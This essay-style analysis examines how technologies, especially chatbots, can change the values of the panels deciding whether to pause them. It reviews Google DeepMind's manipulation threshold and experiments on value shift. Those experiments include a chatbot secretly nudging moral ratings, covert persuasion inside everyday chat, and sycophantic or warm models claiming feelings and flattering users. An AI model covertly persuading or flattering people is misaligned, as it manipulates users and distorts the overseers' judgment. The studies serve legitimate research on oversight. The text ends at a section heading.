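# Pausing a technology that changes the values of the people judging it

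## How a technology can change the people who decide whether to pause it

A pause trigger is a rule that halts or limits a technology when someone judges that a stated condition holds. Drug regulators act on such rules when they suspend a medicine whose side effects turn out worse than its trials suggested, and several AI companies have adopted them for their most capable models. The condition nearly always concerns harm, and some person or panel has to decide how bad the harm is. Most medicines don't change the values behind that decision. A heart drug, for example, does not alter what a regulator thinks of heart failure. But a social network, a companion chatbot or a contraceptive can change what people care about, possibly including the people who later decide whether the technology has done too much damage.

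In this section, the judges are the experts or members of the public who decide whether to pause a technology, and their verdict is their rating of how harmful an outcome is. Exposure means using the technology, or living among people who use it, enough for it to affect one's values or standards. Exposure complicates the decision to pause because it can change the judges' verdict on an outcome without changing how much damage the outcome does.

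### What a trigger consists of

Google's threshold for "harmful manipulation" shows the parts of a trigger well. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, announced the threshold in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the rules around it in its April 2026 version.

Google observes the results of early warning evaluations, which its staff run to test how close a model is to a dangerous capability. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the research behind the tests for manipulation. This research included nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, in which AI models tried to sway people's choices in simulated investments and among dietary supplements. The researchers recorded each participant's attitude, randomly assigned people to a model or to a comparison condition without AI, and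 then measured their attitudes again.

A model reaches the capability threshold when it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google's "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, with internal and external experts informing the analysis as needed. Until that body accepts the risk, Google does not release the model outside the company, though it may continue to develop the model and use it internally. This trigger therefore works mostly as a gate before release, but also partly as a brake, because Google sends material changes in its safety case back to the same body after release.

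Only the test results among these parts resemble an instrument reading. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is and what incidents have already happened, among other things, and it concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Providers of AI models also rely on their own judgment under a European Union code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and to keep adding safeguards until they judge the level of risk acceptable. Google has applied its framework to one of its current models in the *Gemini 4 Argon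 Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

Google's framework lets the judges consider, among other things, what other publicly available models can do, since a new model adds little risk if equally capable rivals with weak safeguards are already on the market. This reasoning about added risk is sound, but it makes the standard shift by design. The same model could fail the test now and pass later, once such rivals are released. Anyone who reads the framework can foresee this shift, but the document would not show a change in what the judges themselves find acceptable.

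King's researchers measured participants' attitudes before and after contact with the model, and compared them with the attitudes of people who had no contact. Google's governance section, a short paragraph on responsibilities, reviews and escalation, contains no comparable check on the people who judge the technology, who work at an AI company and presumably use its products all day. A model that can substantially change beliefs could change theirs. This is only a possibility, since King cautions that results from a controlled laboratory setting do not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

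### Collingridge's dilemma and the step beyond it

Waiting for harm to appear before stopping a technology has a well-known difficulty, which David Collingridge stated in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow. More research alone would not remove this early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them widely and embed them in social and economic life.

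Collingridge's best-known advice was to keep decisions corrigible, meaning easy to correct if they prove mistaken. Genus and Stirling point out that he also recommended keeping several technical options open so that nobody depends on a single one, making systems less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts. A pause trigger is a similar measure, because it lets people start using a technology without knowing its effects while keeping the power to stop.

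All of this assumes that people can judge a technology well once they have seen its effects. Corrigibility is worth having only if people can recognise errors, which requires a standard by which those errors still count as errors. The philosophers of technology Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek questioned this assumption in 2019. They argued that early in a technology's development, nobody knows how it will affect the value frameworks people will later use to evaluate it. By the time its implications for society and morality are clearer, it is harder to steer.

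Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera that Google offered to early buyers in 2013. They found people working out new meanings of privacy as they argued about the device. They thought forecasts of the morals of the distant future were too speculative to rely on, but that regulating without any forecast gave up too much, so they proposed watching values as they form and anticipating modestly from there. Online discussions can show that a meaning is changing, but not how far it has changed across a population or whether a panel would have ruled differently on Glass before and after. Their work still raises a problem for a pause trigger, because people who judge a technology late may have a different idea of what is bad by then. In Collingridge's account, late judges at least know what has happened and can say whether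 it was bad.

When a technology helps to change people's moral beliefs and practices, philosophers call this technomoral change. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, discusses at length how the contraceptive pill helped to transform Dutch sexual morality from the 1960s on. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, use the term for changes in what people take to be good or right and in how they act on it, and leave open whether what is really good or right ever changes. They treat technology as one influence on morals among others, including ideologies, institutions and material conditions.

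Danaher and Sætra distinguish six mechanisms. A technology can add options, make a decision easier or harder, enable new relationships, change the burdens and expectations within existing ones, shift the balance of power in them, or change how people perceive a situation. Most of these work without anyone trying to persuade people. When telephones had wires, a person who had left the house couldn't be reached. Now that people carry mobile phones, those who prefer not to answer have to defend themselves, though no company campaigned for a duty to be reachable. A trigger that covers only manipulation, as Google's does, would therefore miss most of the ways a technology can change the people judging it.

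### An instrument inside the thing it measures

Judging such a technology is mildly self-referential, because the technology affects the people judging it. They are like a steel ruler placed in an oven to measure how much a steel bar expands. The ruler and the bar lengthen at the same rate, so the reading never changes, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that steel does not expand.

The problem in that story is one of measurement, not a logical paradox. A paradox, such as "This sentence is false", has no consistent answer, whereas the ruler gives a definite reading at every temperature and a panel of judges gives a definite verdict at every date. The error lies in comparing the readings, because the marks on the hot ruler no longer stand for the same lengths as when someone wrote "stop at 100 centimetres" into the rule. Unlike a paradox, a measurement problem is open to ordinary fixes,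 such as keeping a second ruler outside the oven.

### How a verdict moves while the outcome stays put

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, because they repeatedly ask patients to rate their own health while illness changes the patients. People with life-threatening diseases reported a stable or even improving quality of life, which puzzled those who had expected the scores to fall. Researchers call this response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as occurring whenever the observed change in a score is not fully explained by change in what the score is meant to measure. Earlier writers had included three kinds of shift in the definition, but Vanier and colleagues treat them as causes of the discrepancy. All three also apply to people judging a technology.

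Recalibration is a change in how a judge uses a rating scale, so that the same harm gets a different number. For example, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After experiencing severe pain from a kidney stone, the patient has a new idea of what 10 means and rates the same back pain at 3. Similarly, a panel that has lived through the leak of a whole country's medical records may rate an ordinary data breach as less serious than it would have before.

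In reprioritisation, the judge comes to weigh one value differently against another. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a car crash that leaves someone with permanent motor deficits, after which good relationships may matter more to that person's quality of life and physical functioning less. Swierstra thinks that moral change under technology mostly takes this form. He describes morality as a force field in which values compete. People give very similar lists when asked which values matter to them, and their differences appear when they have to choose between two values. On his account, the pill changed the balance between values already present in Dutch society, and previously marginal ones became more influential.

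Reconceptualisation goes deepest, because it changes what a judge takes a value to mean. After a depressive disorder, for example, a patient may come to see exhaustion as part of mental health rather than physical health. Transplant surgery provides a technological example. Surgeons needed organs from bodies whose functions had not wholly ceased, but taking vital organs from a living donor was plainly wrong. The new concept of brain death resolved the conflict. As Swierstra notes, it let surgeons take organs from bodies that were alive under the old definition. If a trigger written before that change had been "stop if surgeons remove vital organs from the living", the same operations would have set it off under the old concept but not under the new one.

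The arithmetic is easiest to follow for reprioritisation. Suppose that a technology causes a loss of 8 in friendship and a loss of 2 in convenience, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The judges weight the two losses and add them up, and the trigger fires if the total reaches 6. Before exposure, they give friendship a weight of 0.8 and convenience 0.2, so the total is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 and the trigger fires. After some years of exposure, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the total is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and the trigger does not fire. The losses are the same in both cases, so the fall of 2.4 comes entirely from the change in the judges' weights.

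A smaller shift could also disable the trigger. If *w* is the weight on friendship, the verdict is 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 6*w*, which reaches 6 only when *w* is at least two thirds. A drift from 0.8 to 0.65 would be enough, and the judges might not notice it in themselves.

We also can't tell from the totals alone what caused a fall from 6.8 to 4.4. The weights may stay the same while the judges recalibrate, so that a loss they once scored 8 now gets a 5, and the total is again 4.4. Or the judges may reconceptualise friendship so that daily conversation with a chatbot counts towards it. By the new definition people have lost less, so the judges score the loss at 5 and the total is the same. It is also possible that the judges haven't changed and the loss really has shrunk, because people have found new ways to keep their friends.

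| What changed | Friendship loss, as scored | Weights (friendship, convenience) | Verdict | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before exposure) | 8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 6.8 | fires |
| Reprioritisation | 8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 4.4 | silent |
| Recalibration | 5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 4.4 | silent |
| Reconceptualisation | 5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 4.4 | silent |
| Friendships really recovered | 5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 4.4 | silent |

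In the last row, the trigger works as intended. Vanier and colleagues make the same distinction in their model of how patients adapt to illness. If a tired patient seeks support and becomes less tired, the score improves because the patient's condition has improved, and they do not count that as response shift. They count a change in the patient's answer as response shift only when adaptation causes it directly, rather than by changing the condition.

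Their formal definition suggests a test for response shift. It compares the distribution of observed changes given the real change with the distribution given both the real change and other facts about the respondent, such as how that person has adapted. If the two differ, there is response shift. For a pause trigger, this means that once the outcome is known, a judge's exposure to the technology should not help predict the verdict. If it does, the standard has probably moved. This is not certain, because people who never cared much about friendship may also be the keenest users, and then exposure would predict a lenient verdict without having caused it.

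### False alarms

So far exposure has made the judges more lenient, but it can also make them stricter, and the loop then stops technologies that the original standard would have allowed. For example, a milder product might cause losses scored at 5 for friendship and 2 for convenience. With the original weights, the verdict is 4.4 and the trigger does not fire. If exposure leads the judges to score the same loss of friendship at 8, the verdict rises to 6.8 and the trigger fires, even though nobody is worse off than before.

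The term "response shift" comes from a 1979 study in which, as Vanier and colleagues recount it, Howard and colleagues evaluated an intervention meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic on average, but in interviews they described the intervention as beneficial. Howard's explanation was that it had changed their internal standard, so they now recognised dogmatism they had previously overlooked. A rule to cancel the programme if self-rated dogmatism rose would have ended it even though participants thought it was working.

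Judges can also grow stricter because the harm they look for has become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people coloured dots and asked which were blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. When they made threatening faces rarer, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the task closest to a pause panel's work, participants judged mock research proposals. According to Scientific American, independent raters had checked that these ranged from ethical through ambiguous to unethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to object to innocuous ones. Warning participants about the effect did not remove it, and neither did instructing and paying them to resist it. A pause trigger that cleared away gross harms might therefore make its judges harder to satisfy.

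It is less clear how far this evidence can be relied on. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found the same widening in judgments of which symptoms amount to mental illness, but the effects were small. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) notes that in most research on visual search, rarity makes observers more reluctant to report a target, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. It adds that the direction can depend on whether observers learn after each answer if they were right, which pause panels seldom do. We should therefore expect exposed judges to shift, but we can't be confident in advance about which way.

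Standards for harm also change over decades without any single technology causing the change. The psychologist Nick Haslam called one such change concept creep, and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* gives his example of bullying. In the 1970s the word referred to intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It now also covers new kinds of cases, such as workplace bullying, shunning and online abuse, and milder ones, such as unintentional or one-time acts. Online abuse clearly owes something to technology, but the rest may be natural drift, the change in values that would have happened anyway. If a panel compared its own verdicts across thirty years, the differences would include both kinds of change.

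### Corruption or learning

The argument so far does not show that the judges' original standard is the right one or that it should be protected. The weights could have fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, producing the same verdict of 4.4, for two very different reasons. The technology may have caused people's friendships to wither until they lost their sense of what they were missing. Or people may have discovered that many of their friendships had been tiresome obligations and that an easier daily life was worth more than they had thought.

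The arithmetic can't show which group of judges is right. The technology did harm of 6.8 by the old standard and 4.4 by the new one. The old standard therefore implies that the later judges understated the harm by 2.4, and the new one that the earlier judges overstated it by the same amount. Measuring harm requires a standard, and the two groups would disagree about which one to use.

Some changes in moral judgment are clearly improvements. Swierstra remembers when offering guests a cigarette was good manners. That changed because X-rays showed diseased lungs and computers could find the statistical link between smoking and cancer, and few people would want to return to the earlier view. He concludes from such cases that technology's influence on morality is not in itself a cause for concern and can improve morals, provided that people reflect on it and discuss it openly.

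The cigarette example supports him because people changed their minds in response to new facts, which someone with the old values could accept. His main example, the pill, is harder to use this way. He remarks that most readers today do not regard the change in sexual morality after the pill as corruption. But most of them grew up after the pill, so they are exposed judges, and we would expect them to approve whether the change was learning or corruption. Their approval therefore cannot settle the matter alone. This does not imply that the change was bad, and I doubt many critics of technology would want to reverse it.

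The same doubt arises when people's judgments become stricter. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular interpretations of the growing attention to abuse, bullying and trauma in Western societies: people have become aware of suffering they used to ignore, or they have become over-sensitive. The same survey answers would fit either interpretation.

If the trigger for a pause always depends on the current judges' values, the technology can prevent the pause by changing those values. Always using the original judges' values avoids this problem but leaves no room for what people have learned since. How the values changed matters a lot, because people's judgment seems to keep its authority when the cause is new facts and open argument, but not when it is dependence or manipulation. People can only examine the cause of a shift, though, if they know it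 has happened.

Three remedies may help when a technology changes the values of the people judging it. A pre-exposure baseline records people's values and verdicts before the technology reaches them, so that later verdicts can be compared with it. A committed judgment is a verdict or threshold that people fix before exposure and that is meant to bind later judges. An unexposed control group consists of people outside the technology's reach, whose verdicts can be compared with those of exposed people on the same outcome.

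## What experiments show about exposure and judgment

Baselines, committed judgments and control groups all take money and effort, and a regulator needs them only if exposure changes people's judgment. Their value depends on how large the change is and how long it lasts. Researchers have tested for such changes mostly with chatbots, because they can still randomly assign people to different chatbots.

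The experiments bear on three separate problems. Exposure can change what people value, it can lead them to approve of a product that does them no good, and people can be wrong about what a product does to them even if their values stay the same. A record of people's earlier values would show whether those values had changed, but it would not correct a mistake about the product's effects.

Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. If a treatment raises scores by half a standard deviation, written d = 0.5, the average treated person scores higher than about 69% of untreated people.

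### Values after a conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values without trying to. In a preregistered study, with the plan fixed in advance, they asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One stranger, for example, was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that they and their partner liked. After each piece of advice, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text that the same three models had produced. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think, but not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

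The questionnaire consists of short portraits of people with different values, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each portrait resembles them. Rahman and colleagues averaged the ratings for personal values, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and care for others. Because the score is a difference, it stays the same if a person starts rating everything one point higher. It therefore measures reprioritisation and is unaffected by at least this simple kind of recalibration.

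After the conversation, scores had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than in the group that only read (d = 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT). Most of the movement came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers values like achievement and power, and participants did not report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without a chatbot, the differences between the three chatbot groups and the readers ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points and were indistinguishable from zero.

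The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may come from extra time spent on the dilemma. If the result holds, it matters mainly on the day of a decision, because a judge who talks a case through with a chatbot just before voting might give more weight to personal gain than they would a day later. A short delay might be enough to prevent this. Affected judges would be hard to identify by asking who was impressed, because participants' ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted. Written reasons could also preserve some of the influence, since Rahman and colleagues found that people's advice reused words and ideas from their own conversation.

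A chatbot that does try to change people's minds may have a longer effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people (average age 23) at the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to move their ratings towards the middle of the scale, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

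When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 about two weeks later. Only 26 participants heard it argue for strictness, and their average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the cases from the neutral conversations changed little. This experiment comes closest to the problem of a pause trigger, because the same people judged the same acts again and gave a different verdict.

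The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the paper's abstract, where values of d reach about 2. Those values describe changes within subgroups. An overall index that compares the two chatbots gives d = 0.18 straight after the conversation and 0.41 two weeks later. Some of the change might also have happened without persuasion, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing them. The neutral cases are little help in estimating how much, because their average rating was already close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but the study had 53 participants, so the finding still needs to be replicated.

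Participants also said how severely the wrongdoer should suffer for the act, and those answers did not shift consistently. This is mildly reassuring for a pause trigger, because a panel that comes to see a harm as less bad may not change its view of what to do about it as much.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Teng and colleagues made sure the persuasive conversation took place, but a company that wanted to soften the public's view of its product would have to reach people while they were asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied this situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

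The participants spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot platform the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that looked for natural openings to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of these other participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

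Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity does not explain everything, because participants whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded than the rest, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of persuasion over the eight weeks. Participants were also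 slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it.

These results count strongly against the fear that a company could quietly talk a whole population out of its objections. But they apply to one instruction about one policy, and the researchers had deliberately kept the chatbot restrained. Every group also used a chatbot for twelve weeks, so the comparison can't detect any change in views that daily use caused equally in all of them.

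A smaller experiment within the same study probably fits a pause panel better than the eight weeks of passing remarks, because panel members would have to discuss the technology as part of their job. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented social media favourably to some participants and gave the others a balanced account. The favourable version improved people's views of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a chatbot can modestly change people's opinion of a technology for at least some weeks if they set out to discuss it.

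### Approval without benefit

People can approve of a product without benefiting from it, so a trigger based on user satisfaction may miss harm. Such a trigger would be meant to avoid the question of values, but it assumes that people stop liking products that harm them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to one. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user.

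In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people grew sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness rose faster among users of the warm versions. These users also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists describe as a split between liking and wanting. The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (assessed with questions about depression, anxiety and wellbeing), loneliness or social connection.

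Someone deciding whether to pause such a product would get a different impression from each measure. Ratings of the warm versions fell, demand for them rose, and health did not change. Sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A pause would also take the product away, so judges who use it would be voting while facing the same loss, and might want the product most at that point.

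Kirk and colleagues also found changes in how people understood AI. Users of the warm versions placed their AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and they were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation, and it had no such effect on their beliefs about consciousness a month later. Seeing one chatbot as something of a friend could be a step towards a new concept of friendship, in which daily conversation with a chatbot makes up for lost human friends, though it is not yet that change.

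People can also reward bad advice with their approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

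The sycophantic responses made people feel more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively. Participants still rated the quality of these responses about 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues took all these measurements in the same session, so they do not show whether anyone thought differently later.

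The same tension appears outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. Severe potential was rare, and even the most common kind, the potential to distort reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

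This is a correlation, and it concerns potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Some users did come back, though, and expressed regret about sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up records approval at the moment of use, so it would miss this kind of regret.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar gap between approval and accuracy, but no sign that it did harm. They told one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, this version answered correctly 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the same model without special instructions and 9% for a strongly sycophantic version. The 398 people who used the versions to discuss policy or get help with emails found the accurate one less respectful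 and less satisfying. But whichever version they used, their emails were about equally good, and they changed their opinions about equally often.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophantic advice can still help people. In the experiment, 1,500 people made a series of decisions from a pool of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. Unlike most studies in this field, this one includes a comparison with decisions made without a chatbot.

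The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less but did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the information that remains.

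Their result does not contradict that of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one but not with having no chatbot. A flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. However, the convergence is only partly good news for a pause trigger. In tasks with a correct answer, it is consistent with people learning something. Matters of taste or morality lack that check, and AI advice that brings a divided panel closer together changes its verdict, whether for better or worse.

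The findings on what users like are also more consistent than they seem. Cheng's participants preferred a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models over a less sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Kirk's study, moderately warm models were more popular than very warm ones. Approval seems to peak at or near the level of flattery and warmth that commercial products already have. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a product is harmless, but there is no sign that users will reward companies for unlimited flattery.

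### Mistakes about what the technology does

Even judges whose values haven't changed can reach the wrong verdict if they misperceive the technology's effects. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how large this error can be among skilled users. Sixteen software developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task.

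Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). The speed result is out of date, because the tools were from early 2025 and METR (2026) considers it likely that AI now speeds such developers up. The gap between belief and measurement is still informative, because the researchers calculated the slowdown from working times the developers had reported themselves. Each developer did a given task only once, with or without AI, so nobody could compare the two directly. Users of most technologies have the same problem, since they cannot, for example, live through the same ten years both with and without social media.

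It is less clear whether people would make a mistake this large today. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered the earlier findings about overestimation. If so, knowing about the error may help people correct for it. But the staff may also do different work from other respondents, and the survey did not measure anyone's real gains.

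Outside experts did no better than the developers. Becker and colleagues asked specialists in economics and machine learning to predict the result of the trial. The economists expected AI to shorten the work by 39%, and the machine learning specialists expected 38%. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result of theirs, and 82% expected AI advice to drive people apart. The experts were too optimistic about AI in the first case and too pessimistic in the second. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, these two cases suggest that a trigger can't correct for them with a fixed allowance, and that a panel should measure effects directly wherever possible.

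### When harm becomes rare or common

The experiments with coloured dots and mock research proposals showed how judges can raise false alarms as real harm becomes rare. Their design makes it unlikely that boredom or practice explains the effect. Levari and colleagues showed each participant 240 research proposals. After the first 96, they made unethical proposals rarer for only one group. The other group saw as many unethical proposals at the end as at the start, and its standard stayed the same.

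The effect also runs in reverse. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. They tested this only with colours, but if it also holds for harm, it would be the more worrying direction for a pause trigger. As a harmful technology spreads and cases of harm become more common, judges might stop counting the milder ones.

Feedback after each answer can make people narrow what they call "blue" instead of widening it. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed this with 51 people in an online version of the dot experiment. Participants could tell the colours apart equally well with and without feedback, so only their threshold for saying "blue" had moved.

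In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just completed a round with feedback did not widen their concept in a later round without it. This suggests that a panel could train on cases with known answers before it starts work, which might do more than the warnings and payments that failed in the original experiments. But nobody has such answers for the harms of a new technology, so the panel would have to train on someone's earlier verdicts and would inherit that person's standard.

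### Years and whole populations

None of these experiments lasted as long as the changes that worry critics of technology, and few compared people exposed to AI with people who had no contact with it.

| Study | Participants | Last measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | next task, same session | people who read AI text |
| Teng and colleagues | 53 | about two weeks later | same people with a neutral chatbot |
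| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | after eight weeks | users of an unmodified chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | after four weeks | users of colder versions |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,604 | same session | people with less flattering AI advice |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,500 | same session | people deciding without a chatbot |

Short studies can't show whether small effects add up. Suppose a conversation shifts a person's values by 0.4 points on Rahman's scale and all but 1% of that fades. The remaining 0.004 points would be far too small for a study of 200 people to detect, but if every conversation left that much, 250 conversations would shift the person by a full point. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues are some evidence against this build-up, but they covered only passing remarks about a single policy over eight weeks. An experiment lasting several years would give a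 better answer, though companies would have replaced the product many times before it ended.

Studies of individuals also miss what people absorb from those around them. Even people who never wanted a mobile phone are expected to be reachable by one. Suppose that using a technology makes a person's verdict on its harm 0.2 points more lenient, and that living in a society where most people use it adds another 1 point for everyone. A trial comparing users with non-users in that society would find a difference of only 0.2 points, because the extra point affects both groups equally. Members of a national panel who use the technology would have shifted by 1.2 points, six times the difference found in the trial.

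To detect the larger shift, researchers would have to compare whole communities that adopt a technology at different times and follow them for years. They would also need to ask people the question a pause panel has to answer. The experiments asked about values, moral judgments, policies and satisfaction with a chatbot, but none had people decide whether a technology had done enough harm to stop it, and then decide again after living with it.

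## When approval after the fact should count

Suppose that a panel votes to stop a technology, the pause never happens, and ten years later the same people vote to keep it. The company that sells it could defend the second vote with a simple argument:

1. People who have lived with a technology know it best.
2. The people who have lived with this one approve of it.
3. If the people who know a technology best approve of it, it has done no serious harm.
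4. So this technology has done no serious harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to say which premise is false. Each premise is at least partly true of some technologies, and the third causes the most trouble.

### What exposed people know

L. A. Paul's philosophy book *Transformative Experience* (2014) provides a strong defence of the first premise. It is about experiences that change people in two ways. They teach people something they can't learn otherwise, just as nobody can learn the taste of durian from a description, and they change people's core preferences. Becoming a parent is the standard example. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and they can't rely on their current preferences, because having the child will change those too. Paul concludes that people can't make such decisions rationally in the usual way, by comparing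 how much each life would be worth to them.

If using a technology is such an experience, unexposed judges don't know what it is like. A person who has always had friends nearby may underrate what a companion chatbot gives to someone who is alone, and surveying people before exposure wouldn't correct that mistake. But on Paul's account, exposed judges aren't simply better placed, because they gain new preferences along with the new knowledge. The standard they judge by may have moved, and there may be nobody who has the new knowledge and the old values.

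Testimony could narrow the gap. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, argues that parents can predict what their child will come to prefer by listening to people who have had similar experiences, even if the parents cannot imagine those experiences. Unexposed judges could likewise listen to users and former users, then apply their own standard to what they hear.

People are also better judges of what a technology is like to use than of what it does. The software developers in METR's trial knew how it felt to work with AI but were wrong about whether it saved them time. The first premise is therefore true of the experience of using a technology, but often false of its effects.

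The second premise depends on whom the company asks and when. A survey of current users leaves out people who quit and people who never used the product but suffered from others' use of it. It also misses regret that comes later, as happened with some users of Claude.

### Consent that comes later

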